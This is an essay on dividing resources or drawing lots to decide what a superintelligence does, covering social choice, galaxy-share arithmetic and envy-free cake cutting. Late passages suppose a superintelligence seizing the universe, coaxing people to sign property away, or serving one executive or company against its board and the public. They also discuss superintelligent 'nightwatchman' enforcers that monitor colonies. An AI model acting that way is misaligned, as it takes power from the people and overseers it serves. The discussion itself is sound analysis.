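# Dividing resources or drawing lots instead of deciding collectively what a superintelligence should do

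## What does it mean to divide or draw lots instead of deciding together?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. If it is to serve everyone, someone has to settle what it should do when people want different things. One approach is to use a collective decision rule, which combines everyone's preferences into a single instruction that binds them all. Two alternatives avoid combining preferences. People could divide the resources that the AI will manage, so that each person directs a share alone, within common limits. Or they could hold a random ballot, in which everyone names an option, an official draws one ballot at random, and the AI carries out the option on it. Economists call this "random dictatorship" because the person whose ballot is drawn decides for everybody.

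Developers of today's language models already face a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function to these comparisons and then tune the model towards high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people comparing answers hold conflicting views, fitting one score to all of them amounts to choosing between those views. Under idealised conditions, with complete data and a separate score for every answer, the standard fitting method ranks answers by how often a randomly chosen person prefers each one to a randomly chosen rival. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method, which tends to favour an answer that most people find tolerable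 over one that a narrow majority likes best. Many developers first replace each split verdict with the majority's view, which produces a different voting rule. Developers therefore adopt a voting rule even if they never consider disagreement. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, to help them choose the rule.

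### Ten people and ten units

Suppose ten people control ten equal units of resources, such as land, energy or computing power. Six of them want gardens, three want archives and one wants wilderness. Each wants all ten units to go to their own project.

Under majority rule the group adopts whatever more than half of its members support. Gardens have six votes, so gardens get everything.

Under unanimity, the group changes nothing unless every member agrees. If the only proposals are gardens everywhere, archives everywhere and wilderness everywhere, and each person holds out for their favourite, nothing changes.

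An individual veto lets each person block a proposal. This is slightly weaker than requiring unanimity, because someone who is indifferent or absent doesn't block it. The difference doesn't matter here, since even the gardens draw four objections.

| Method | Gardens | Archives | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 10 units | none | none |
| Unanimity or individual veto | as before | as before | as before |
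| Division into equal shares | 6 units | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Random ballot | 60% chance of all 10 | 30% chance of all 10 | 10% chance of all 10 |

Over many draws, the random ballot would also give gardens an average of six units, archives three and wilderness one. But the ten people would hold only one draw if they were deciding the future of their resources once and for all.

With two options, the case for majority rule is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952: majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when votes change. With three options, a problem can arise that the French philosopher Condorcet described in 1785. In a changed version of the example, four people prefer gardens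 to archives to wilderness, three prefer archives to wilderness to gardens, and three prefer wilderness to gardens to archives. Gardens now beat archives by seven votes to three, archives beat wilderness by seven to three, and wilderness beats gardens by six to four, so each option loses to one of the others. The group could choose the option with the most first choices, which is again gardens, but six of the ten would rather have wilderness.

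Unanimity rules and vetoes avoid the circle by favouring the status quo, which stays in place without any votes. They therefore fail May's condition that a rule treat both options alike. There can be good reasons to favour one option, as when juries presume innocence. In the ten-person case, though, this gives the strongest bargaining position to whoever is most content with the status quo, since that person loses least by refusing.

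### Preferences, utilities and chances

Comparing these methods requires a few terms from economics and decision theory. A person prefers gardens to archives when gardens are more desirable to them, which is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A list of preferences ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much more desirable one is than another. Utility represents those differences by assigning numbers to outcomes.

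Suppose the wilderness supporter assigns a utility of 0 to no wilderness, 5 to one unit and 20 to all ten, so the first unit matters a great deal to her and each of the other nine adds less. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The random ballot gives her a 10 per cent chance of 20 and a 90 per cent chance of 0, so its expected utility is 2. She prefers division, which gives her one unit, with a utility of 5. Someone who thinks a single unit is barely wilderness might assign it a utility of 1 and the full ten 20. That person would prefer the ballot, because its expected utility is still 2 and division would give them only 1.

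These numbers describe one person's preferences and give little information about anybody else's. If the wilderness supporter multiplied all her numbers by ten, she would still make the same choices. The economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen and many later theorists disagreed, at least when it comes to judging how well off a society is rather than just counting votes. Division and the random ballot let a group go ahead without settling that dispute, because nobody has to find out whether the wilderness supporter wants wilderness more than a gardener wants a garden. The drawback is that both methods give a desperate wish no more weight than a mild preference.

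A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. If nobody minds what the others do with their units, moving from the current situation to the 6–3–1 division is a Pareto improvement for the ten people. Moving from that division to gardens everywhere would make six people better off and four worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

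When chance or uncertainty is involved, it matters when one makes this judgement. The encyclopedia's example is a duel. Two men may both prefer to fight because each overrates his chance of winning. The duel is then an improvement for both ex ante, meaning before the outcome is known and by the prospects as each man sees them. It cannot be an improvement for both ex post, judged by what each man got. A random ballot need not rest on such an error, because everyone can know the odds, but the two judgements can still differ. Ex ante, all ten people have the same one-in-ten chance of deciding. Ex post, one person has decided, and if that person is the wilderness supporter, the other nine have nothing that they asked for. Under division, each person has one unit both ex ante and ex post.

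A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences. Suppose four people want gardens, four want archives and two want wilderness, the option with the most votes wins, and the chair breaks ties in favour of gardens. If everyone votes honestly, gardens win. But a wilderness supporter who prefers archives to gardens can vote for archives, which then win by five votes to four. No single voter could change the result this way in the original split of six, three and one, but a strategy-proof method must prevent such gains under every possible combination of preferences.

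### Coherent extrapolated volition

One collective instruction that comes up often in this debate is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a superintelligence do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought longer, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up in closer contact with one another. A person's "extrapolated volition" is what they would want after such improvements. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Fred asks for box A because he believes that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only where these improved wishes agree. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear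 one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to take less consensus than steering everyone towards one particular future. If people's wishes did not cohere at all, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and harmlessly.

The Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives two examples of how the AI would handle disagreement. In the first, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips (a stock example of a badly directed AI's goal), so the AI prevents that. People would not agree on pizza toppings, so it leaves the toppings alone. In the second, two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both like. If there is none, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins".

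Each person can have their own pizza, so people can decide separately, but the two drinkers have to make do with the same juice, so they could draw lots. CEV would settle only part of the ten-person case. All ten would presumably want nobody to wreck the units, and the AI would prevent that. If the six, the three and the one still disagreed after all the extra knowledge and thought, something like a division or a draw would have to decide the rest. Yudkowsky's weighing of strong wishes against weak ones might let the wilderness supporter prevail on some point she cared about intensely, but only if the AI could compare the strength of different people's wishes, which Arrow thought meaningless.

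Yudkowsky considered a superintelligence that gives every individual their own wish. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement but rejected it as a starting point because it cannot be reversed. People can use a collective procedure to move to individual control, but if they begin with individual control, they have no procedure for rewriting the terms on which their separate domains interact. The programmers would therefore have to get those terms right the first time. They would also have to define what counts as an individual. He worried about infants in particular, because an AI that served only the wishes an infant actually has might never let the infant grow into an adult.

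This is a serious argument against shares whose terms nobody can amend. It is weaker against a division that includes a procedure for amendment, although any such procedure is itself a collective decision rule, so some of the original disagreement returns. Deciding collectively could also lead to irreversible steps. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He called this "a real possibility" and declined to rule it out in advance, because he thought programmers who wrote in their own safeguards would be taking the decision away from humanity.

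### What the AI is assumed to do

Everything so far assumes that the superintelligence does what people direct it to do, which is a very large assumption. Yudkowsky separated the problem of choosing a good task for an AI from the problem of building one that would stick to any task without destroying humanity, and he thought the second was much harder. Arbital likewise presents CEV as something to attempt only if one is extremely confident in one's ability to align an AI, meaning to make it pursue the intended goal. Without that ability, assigning people shares of the future would not give them control over those shares, and it would hardly matter whose ballot was drawn.

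Even granting the assumption, most of the practical questions remain open. The example assumes that there are ten people and that each counts once. Arbital's version of CEV starts from all humans now alive, including young children, and lets their extrapolated wishes determine whether to include animals or the dead, but the founders of a scheme of shares would have to decide whom to include before distributing anything. The example also assumes ten equal units, although real resources differ in kind and some cannot be divided. It does not settle whether people should give their instructions directly or through a delegate, meaning an AI or an idealised representative that bargains or votes for them. And an AI that reliably follows directions will follow cruel ones too unless the common limits forbid it, so the wilderness supporter could have used her unit to hurt the gardeners if she had wanted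 to.

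## What would an equal share of the future amount to, and who would get one?

The published proposals for dividing the real future differ on what a share consists of, when people receive it, and who is entitled to one. Each would let people direct something of their own without asking everyone else.

### What the proposals would hand out

In the notes to his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler sketched a scheme for dividing space equally among all people, once. Each person would permanently own a portion, could sell it or give it away, and would provide for any descendants out of it. Drexler feared that if people could instead claim whatever they used first, as homesteaders once did, someone would release a self-copying machine and claim every unowned object in the universe as fast as the copies could reach it. If people kept redividing everything equally as newcomers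 arrived, he expected the groups that grew fastest to end up with nearly all of it. *Re: Land rights* (Finney, 2001), a message to an online mailing list, quotes Drexler's passage and responds to it.

Drexler called the date of this division "Inheritance Day" and suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin's flight and thirty years after the first space shuttle's. He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, answers that stand out, so that people settle on them even when they cannot negotiate. Drexler thought that equal division stood out in this way and that a definite date, announced early, would help people converge on it. He left it to lawyers to work out what "equal division" means in practice.

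He also relied on a treaty's description of space as the common heritage of all mankind. But the Moon Treaty, as quoted in O'Brien's *Beyond UNISPACE*, aims at "an equitable sharing by all States Parties" in the benefits of the Moon's resources, so any claim would belong to governments rather than individuals. If every state received an equal share, the amount per person would be several thousand times larger in Iceland than in India.

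Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, arrived at a similar scheme from economics. Once AI surpasses people at every task, they argue, people may earn little or nothing from their skills while the owners of capital earn extraordinary returns. The least disruptive response may be to give people capital, as tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. Like Drexler, they want to distribute these rights only once, but they would do it in instalments, so a person who sold the first too cheaply would still receive later ones.

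Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving each person a simulated universe instead of territory. A superintelligence would continually adjust each universe to its owner's wishes. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, and either could leave. Yampolskiy likes this approach because nobody has to merge incompatible preferences, which he considers the hardest part of aligning an AI with many people. He doesn't say how many resources each universe would get, and he lists allocating resources between universes as an unsolved problem. He does cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of efficiently simulated universes, which would be over a hundred for each person now alive.

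*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would also give everyone a separate utopia, which an AI advocate would build from that person's extrapolated volition. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of one utopia as a weapon against another. Roko expects that once people control separate places, most human conflict will become negotiation over how much money or other general-purpose resources each person gets. That would be easier than arguing over values, but people would still need a way to set the size of the shares.

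### The arithmetic of an equal share

*If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that there are 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the part that people or their machines could still influence. It assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy. An equal division among the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive would give each person about 2.4 galaxies, or 240 billion stars.

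An equal share shrinks to about 12 stars if settlers never leave the Milky Way, and to one 8.3-billionth of the Sun if they never leave the solar system. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the Sun's output at about a billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth. On that round figure, each person's share of the Sun would still equal about an eighth of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

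None of these portions would be available soon. Light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes more than two million years to reach us, so most owners would own galaxies they could not see as they are now, let alone use. Galaxies also differ in size, age and distance, so 2.4 of one kind may be worth far more than 2.4 of another.

Whether such a share is enough depends on what its owner wants. A tiny part of the solar-system share could be enough for someone who wants a garden and a long, comfortable life, but someone who wants as many happy beings as possible to exist could use every star and still want more.

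### Newcomers, copies and created minds

The figure of 2.4 galaxies holds only for today's population. If everyone alive at any time had an equal claim and population grew by 1 per cent a year, each person's share would shrink to one star after about 2,600 years. Settlers would still be nowhere near Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

The unequal growth that worried Drexler could also have large effects within a few centuries. Suppose 99 per cent of people keep their numbers constant while the remaining 1 per cent double theirs every 30 years. The growing group reaches half of the population after about 200 years and 99 per cent after about 400. If resources were continually redivided equally, it would then hold 99 per cent of them. If they were divided only once, it would still hold just the 1 per cent that its ancestors received, an average of about 24 million stars per member, while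 members of the other group would still own an average of 2.4 galaxies each.

This is a good argument for making each family provide for its new members from its own share. But that arrangement is harder on the children, who did not choose how many siblings or cousins to have. A single division gives an equal share to everyone alive on one date, and people born later inherit whatever their ancestors kept.

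Copying would shorten these centuries to weeks. If a person existed as software and the number of copies doubled every day, after 33 days the copies would outnumber everyone now alive. Yampolskiy imagines snapshots of one person at different ages, each living in its own universe. Drexler anticipated a slower version of the problem. If anyone found a way to raise human reproduction rates tenfold before Inheritance Day, he wanted the division backdated to 12 April of the previous year. His rule suggests the founders of such a scheme should fix the list of claimants before copying becomes possible, or at least before people know the date.

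One could also treat all copies of a person as a single claimant. That works on the day of copying, when they are nearly identical. After a thousand years of separate lives, they might have no more in common than distant cousins, and denying each of them a separate claim would look arbitrary.

Minds that people create from scratch pose the same problem. Roko expects that most people, given the resources, will want to fill their utopias with other people and place themselves at the top. If each new inhabitant could claim an equal share from the common pool, people could take resources from everyone else by creating inhabitants. But if new inhabitants had no claim, most of the people in the future might live on somebody else's estate and own nothing. It seems more workable to require whoever creates a mind to endow it from their own share. Drexler left such provision to parents' goodwill, but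 leaving it voluntary for created minds would make them entirely dependent on their makers.

### A reserve or a dividend instead of one division

A scheme could hold some resources back to distribute later. The best-known recent discussion comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on governing space considers distributing a tenth of the resources at once, another tenth after a century and another after a thousand years. On the figures above, the first distribution would give each living person about a quarter of a galaxy. If the population had doubled by the second, each person would then receive about an eighth.

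A reserve gives later arrivals something of their own and lets people correct a bad rule before it has been applied to everything. But it also rewards any group that multiplies before the next payment, so the growth problem recurs with each payment. The founders could fix each family's portion of the later payments in advance, but newcomers would then depend on their ancestors again, which the reserve was meant to prevent.

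Under a continuing dividend, a common body would keep the resources, charge users rent and pay everyone an equal income. If the population grows, each payment falls unless the rent rises equally fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a "Citizen's Dividend", and its human population barely grows during the 2030s, so this hardly dilutes the payments. A dividend protects people who would otherwise sell their whole inheritance early, but someone has to manage the resources, set the rent and decide who may use what, which are the collective decisions that a division was supposed to avoid.

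Forethought would rather put off permanent allocation. It argues that nobody is yet wise enough to know how people should use space resources, so laws about them should expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project behind the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

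Drexler wanted ownership to be permanent so that people could plan and provide for their descendants. Forethought fears that permanent ownership would preserve a mistake. The case for waiting is strong if everyone waits, but a country or company that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system during the delay could outgrow all the others. Forethought therefore proposes both a delay and restrictions on such seizures.

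### Who counts, and for how much?

Drexler thought equal division would strike people as the obvious answer. A commenter on the Arbital page about CEV disputes this and lists rival ways of weighting people's influence. The options include giving equal weight to all living people, to all humans who have ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, as well as weighting people by their present influence or giving weight to future generations. The commenter does not think any of these is a strong focal point.

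The choice makes an enormous difference. The table counts a galaxy as 100 billion stars and assumes that about 100 billion people have ever lived. Its wealth figures come from *If the stars were given out today*, which applies a bank's estimates of how wealth is distributed to the whole affectable universe.

| Basis for the shares | Average share of one claimant |
|---|---|
| Equal, everyone now alive | 2.4 galaxies |
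| Equal, everyone who has ever lived | 0.2 galaxies |
| Present wealth, person with under $10,000 | 0.03 galaxies |
| Present wealth, person with over $1 million | about 80 galaxies |
| Present wealth, person with $1 billion to $50 billion | about 200,000 galaxies |

The table has no row for future people because their number depends on how present people use the resources. It also cannot include every creature with wishes until somebody decides which creatures have wishes.

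The main text of the Arbital page defends starting with the people now alive. This boundary is simple to draw and includes everyone who could protest or withdraw support, which the dead cannot do. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't do much of either, but their relatives might object to leaving them out, and ignoring powerless people who will live in the resulting future seems worse than ignoring the dead. Under a division, animals would depend on people who care about them to use part of their own shares to protect them. Anyone who thinks animals have claims of their own will regard this as unfair, because it treats protecting them as a personal preference.

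Contributors are a harder case. Under the Arbital page's proposal, people who helped build the AI would have a check on the outcome, weighted by their contributions. They could approve or reject the extrapolation of everyone's wishes, but not edit it. The commenter's objection is about incentives. If fair weights are meant to stop people from fighting over AI, why not give each person just enough influence to make fighting pointless? Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation the scheme needs. On the wealth figures above, someone with a billion dollars holds about one part in 450,000 of the world's wealth. An equal division would give that person one part in 8.3 billion, which is about 18,000 times smaller.

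One answer is that resources will grow so much that nobody will need to mind how big their share is. The commenter accepts this for people who just want to live happy, normal lives, but not for people with wishes about the world at large. Granting any of those wishes uses resources that others want for something else.

Supporters of equal weights also reply that agreeing on a formula matters more than which formula it is. Almost any reasonable division is better for almost everyone than a fight for control of the first superintelligence. "One living person, one weight" is the simplest rule on the list, and other parties could check fairly easily whether an AI's instructions contain it. A formula with credits for investors, ancestors and future generations would give every group more to bargain over. This seems the best argument for equal weights among the living, but it is mainly about reaching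 agreement and gives little reason to think that the dead or the unborn deserve nothing. Sceptics answer that a few powerful people will probably negotiate whatever distribution suits them, and that the equal rule's simplicity gives them no reason to adopt it.

Few people defend weighting shares by present wealth as a principle, but it could happen without anybody choosing it. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on an argument by Dwarkesh Patel and Phil Trammell, sets out the conditions for this. Robots would have to become so capable that labour no longer limited production, so that income went to whoever owned them. Governments would have to do little redistribution, owners would have to keep investing sensibly even though AI was far smarter than they were, and everyone would have to respect private property indefinitely and at any scale. Inequality would then grow without bound, and the most successful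 investors would own galaxies.

Equal shares could have a similar result if people may sell them. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people who were wealthy before superintelligence end up buying other people's claims in space, which leaves a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. Critics of the epilogue objected that unequal shares would mean unequal lifespans. Extra rooms in a mansion soon stop adding much to a life, but a mind needs usable energy to keep running, and any share contains a finite supply, so a person with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as a person with one.

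The calculation assumes that energy is the only thing that limits a life and that owners spend it on prolonging their own. Both lives would also be unimaginably long. Even so, the objection shows that inequality can still matter once everyone is rich, at least to people who want to go on living. The critics would forbid owners to sell, lease or pledge the shares on which their lifespans depend. A ban would also block trades that both parties want for good reasons, such as swapping a distant galaxy for a smaller, closer one. The supplement's milder idea is a waiting period before anyone may sell.

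### Could anyone enforce a claim to a distant galaxy?

Finney objected that Drexler's owners would have trouble keeping what they received. He cited Coase's theorem, the economic result that resources end up in efficient use whoever owns them at first, provided that people can trade freely. On that view, he joked, "you might as well have the Pope divide everything up". But trade needs secure titles, and owners on Earth would be far from their property, whereas homesteaders are on the spot and notice intruders. Settlers might turn asteroids into fortresses and make the deeds back home "so much worthless paper". Finney granted that rewarding whoever arrives first could start the race between self-copying machines that Drexler feared, but he thought the race might happen anyway.

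Greater distances make the objection stronger. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that the owners of nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and prepare a response, and each would prefer to leave the work to another. If defence in space is easier than attack, peaceful owners who lived in their own galaxies might be safe, but a squatter who arrived before the owner would be safe too.

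Forethought develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer. It would be called a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people, property and contracts. At its destination, the enforcer would keep decisive military superiority over the colony, monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and require any further probe to carry a copy of itself. It would prevent theft because nobody can punish a distant theft in time.

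The absent owner would then have an agent on site, which answers Finney's objection about distance. But the agent has to arrive first, because one early probe without an enforcer could found a fortified colony and send out more unguarded probes. Somebody would therefore have to control every launch from the solar system before settlement began. Forethought accepts that this might mean delaying expansion until people have decided on the enforcers' design and rules.

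The enforcers would also create dangers. Bad rules might last forever. Voters could in principle change them, but news of a change would take more than two million years to reach Andromeda. The rules also need definitions that nobody has. The supplement to *AI 2040* concedes that an advanced superintelligence might have to reflect for some time to define exactly what counts as torture and slavery. If all the enforcers had the same design, one flaw would endanger every colony. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw, but each additional design would make it more likely that at least one colony had a faulty enforcer.

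Placing several different enforcers in each colony might ease this last problem. For defence against molecular weapons, Peterson and colleagues propose a decentralised network of watchers that monitor one another and act immediately against any that malfunction. The residents would still live under extensive surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea unless designers could guarantee that the enforcers would apply only a narrow code.

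*On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights depend on power and that superintelligence will overturn the present distribution of power. The Aztecs, for example, lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. A superintelligence might prefer to keep the universe for itself, and even one that respected contracts could find a legally binding way to get people to sign their property away. If the AI does what people direct it to do, as assumed here, it would not keep the universe for itself. But a rival owner could still direct it to get people to sign away their property, which is another reason to restrict sales.

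The post's most telling example is a chief executive who has made a superintelligence loyal to himself, and who might not resign just because the board had the legal right to remove him. The writer Scott Alexander, whose views the post disputes, replied in a comment that such a takeover would be hard to arrange. Companies train their models to follow a written specification, and secretly changing it to favour one man would require cooperation from safety staff, who might resign or alert the government. If the specification survived, he wrote, AI might go on obeying national law, and the new economy could grow out of the old one with money still valuable. Another commenter answered that a whole company might favour itself over the rest of the world, even if its chief executive could not betray the company.

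An enforcer would not settle that dispute, because it would protect whatever distribution its makers programmed it to protect. Equal shares would survive only if the people who control the first superintelligence wanted them or could not refuse them. Claims based on present wealth are no safer, and *On Owning Galaxies* also argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary holdings people had when it arrived.

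## How can unlike or indivisible things be shared out fairly?

Even if everyone received 2.4 galaxies, people would disagree about which galaxies were worth having. Someone who wants to visit friends on Earth needs resources close by, while a hermit might pay extra for distance.

Suppose Ann values a unit of near resources at 3 and a unit of far resources at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. There is one unit of each, and half a unit is worth half as much as a whole one. If Ann and Ben split each unit in half, their portions are physically identical and each is worth 2 to its owner. If Ann takes the near unit and Ben takes the far one, each has something worth 3 to them. The second division is a Pareto improvement on the first.

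### Proportional and envy-free division

A division among n people is proportional if each person values their own portion at 1/n of the whole or more. It is envy-free if nobody values another person's portion more than their own. Ann and Ben each value the whole at 4, so a proportional division must give each of them at least 2. Both of the divisions above are proportional and envy-free.

If the value of a portion is the sum of the values of its parts, an envy-free division of everything is also proportional, because a portion that its owner likes at least as much as each of the others must be worth at least the average to her. A proportional division between two people is also envy-free, but one among three people may not be, because someone might value her own portion at a third of the total and a neighbour's at two thirds.

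For two people, cut-and-choose satisfies both standards. One person cuts the resources into two portions that she values equally, and the other takes the portion he prefers. Ann might put two thirds of the near unit in one portion, and the last third plus the whole far unit in the other, since each is worth 2 to her. Ben takes the second portion, which is worth 3⅓ to him, and Ann keeps the first. Ben does better here, but Ann could do better than him if she knew his tastes and cut accordingly. Cut-and-choose guarantees each person at least half the total value by their own valuation, but they may miss the division that gives both of them 3.

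### Dividing among many people

Mathematicians call this problem cake-cutting, where the cake can be anything divisible whose parts differ, such as land or broadcasting time. During the Second World War, the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked his colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster to extend cut-and-choose to more than two people. He brought the problem to economists in 1947 and published it in 1948. In Banach and Knaster's method, one person marks off a slice that he values at exactly 1/n of the cake. Each of the others in turn may trim it to 1/n if they think it is worth more. The last person to trim the slice takes it and leaves, or the first person does if nobody trimmed it, and the rest repeat the process with what remains. Those who let the slice go lose nothing, since they valued it at 1/n or less.

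Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster method in 1984. Each person marks the point that splits the cake into two parts they value equally. The organisers cut at the middle mark, and the people whose marks lie to the left share the left part while the others share the right. Everyone is now in a group half as large, dividing a part they value at half the cake or more. Repeating this for 8.3 billion people would take about 33 rounds, so humanity could carry out a proportional division even if everyone had to answer in person. Each person would also receive a single unbroken piece. However, the method treats the cake as a line, and galaxies that are next to each other on a list may not be close together in space.

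Envy-freeness is much harder to achieve. Walter Stromquist proved in 1980 that an envy-free division always exists, even if everyone must receive one unbroken piece, but his proof doesn't show where to cut. Researchers measure the difficulty by counting how many times people must be asked either what a piece of cake is worth to them or where they would cut to get a piece of a given value.

Around 1960, John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a short procedure for three people. Ann cuts the cake into three pieces that she values equally. Ben trims his favourite piece until it ties with his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. Carol picks a piece, then Ben picks (he must take the trimmed piece if Carol left it), and Ann gets the last one. Ann's piece is never the trimmed one, so she wouldn't envy the person who holds the trimmed piece even if that person also received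 all the trimmings. Whichever of Ben and Carol has an untrimmed piece then cuts the trimmings into three parts that he or she values equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks first, then Ann, then the cutter.

Methods for larger groups also rely on Ann's kind of protection, which researchers call domination. An organiser allocates most of the cake without envy, then looks for people who wouldn't mind if the others received everything that is left. Those people leave with what they have, and a smaller group divides the rest. In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a method that always finishes, but the number of questions it may need has no upper limit, even for four people. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) gave the first method with a limit that depends only on the number of people. That limit was a tower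 of exponents six levels high, which for four people far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Progress then came quickly in the autumn of 2026. Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, reduced the limit to roughly 2ⁿ. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*, used random sampling to reduce the average number of questions to about n³⁰. Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, reports a method without randomness that needs on the order of n⁶ log n questions. This paper is a preprint, but Aziz has also released a computer-checkable proof of its main claim.

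For 8.3 billion people, ignoring constant factors, Aziz's limit comes to about 10⁵¹ questions each. An AI delegate that answered a billion questions a second on Ann's behalf would need about 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Better methods may exist, but Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) prove in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* that any exact method that always succeeds can need at least n(n − 1)/2 questions on average for n people. That is about four billion questions per person, which would take the same delegate four seconds. An exact envy-free division for everyone alive might therefore be quick or hopelessly slow, depending on how many questions the best possible method needs.

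These exact methods may also give each person many scattered slivers, which wouldn't suit Ann if she wanted one territory. Stromquist showed in 2008 that if every portion must be a single piece, no method can guarantee an exact envy-free division for three or more people in a finite number of questions. People could accept a small amount of envy instead. Mackenzie (2026) finds in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* that for up to five people, each extra decimal place of precision then adds only a moderate number of questions. With seven or more, each extra decimal place can multiply the number of questions. The case of six is still open.

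Some people may also actively dislike what others want. A physicist might prize a region near a black hole that a farmer would consider dangerous. For three or more people with such mixed tastes, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that no method can keep the average number of questions under any fixed limit, even if the division only has to be close to envy-free. Their proof uses enormous likes and dislikes that almost cancel out, so it doesn't rule out methods that work when people's feelings are more moderate. It also assumes that someone has to take every part. If owners may leave unwanted regions alone, the region near the black hole has zero value to the farmer rather than negative value, and the ordinary methods apply.

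### A market with equal budgets

If the resources come in a limited number of uniform kinds, the organisers can avoid envy without asking any questions by giving everyone an equal share of each kind. But this is how Ann and Ben ended up with 2 each, when both could have had 3. In *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974), the economist Hal Varian therefore defines a fair division as one that is both envy-free and efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

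A market can produce such a division if everyone starts with the same budget. Suppose the organisers give Ann and Ben one token each and post a price for each kind of resource. Ann and Ben say what they would buy, and the organisers raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over until demand matches supply. With one unit of each kind, this happens when both prices are one token. Ann buys the near unit, because it is worth 3 to her and the far unit only 1, and Ben buys the far unit.

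Nobody envies anyone in such a market. Budgets are equal, so Ann could have bought Ben's portion if she had preferred it. The division is also efficient. Anything Ann would like better costs more than her token, and anything Ben would like at least as much costs at least his. A change that helped Ann without hurting Ben would therefore cost more than two tokens, but all the resources on sale together cost exactly two.

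The prices matter more when tastes are lopsided. Suppose ten people are sharing five near units and five far ones. Nine have Ann's tastes, and only Ben prefers the far units. Demand matches supply when a near unit costs one and a half tokens and a far unit half a token. Ben buys two far units, which are worth 6 to him. The other nine share the five near units and the three remaining far ones, for portions worth 2 each. An equal split of each kind would also have given everyone a portion worth 2, so Ben keeps the entire gain from trade. None of the others envies him, since two far units are worth only 2 to them, but they might still ask why his unusual tastes should get him a portion worth three times as much to him as theirs are to them.

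In a 1981 essay on equality of resources, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an imaginary auction. Shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island each receive an equal number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. An auctioneer puts everything on the island up for sale, and anyone may ask for a lot to be split into smaller ones. The auction goes on until everything is sold and nobody wants to run it again. On this view, what matters is how much other people give up when someone takes a resource, which Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* call opportunity costs. The others give up little if Ben takes the two far units, so he may have both.

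Dworkin thought an equal distribution must pass an "envy test", under which nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle to their own. He recognised that some very bad divisions also pass this test. Suppose an AI turned all the resources into archives and gave everyone an identical one. Nobody could prefer another person's archive to their own, but people who wanted gardens or wilderness would have good reason to complain. An auction of the raw resources would have let them bid for something else. A superintelligence could convert resources this way on a huge scale, so a scheme of shares should divide them before anyone decides what to make from them.

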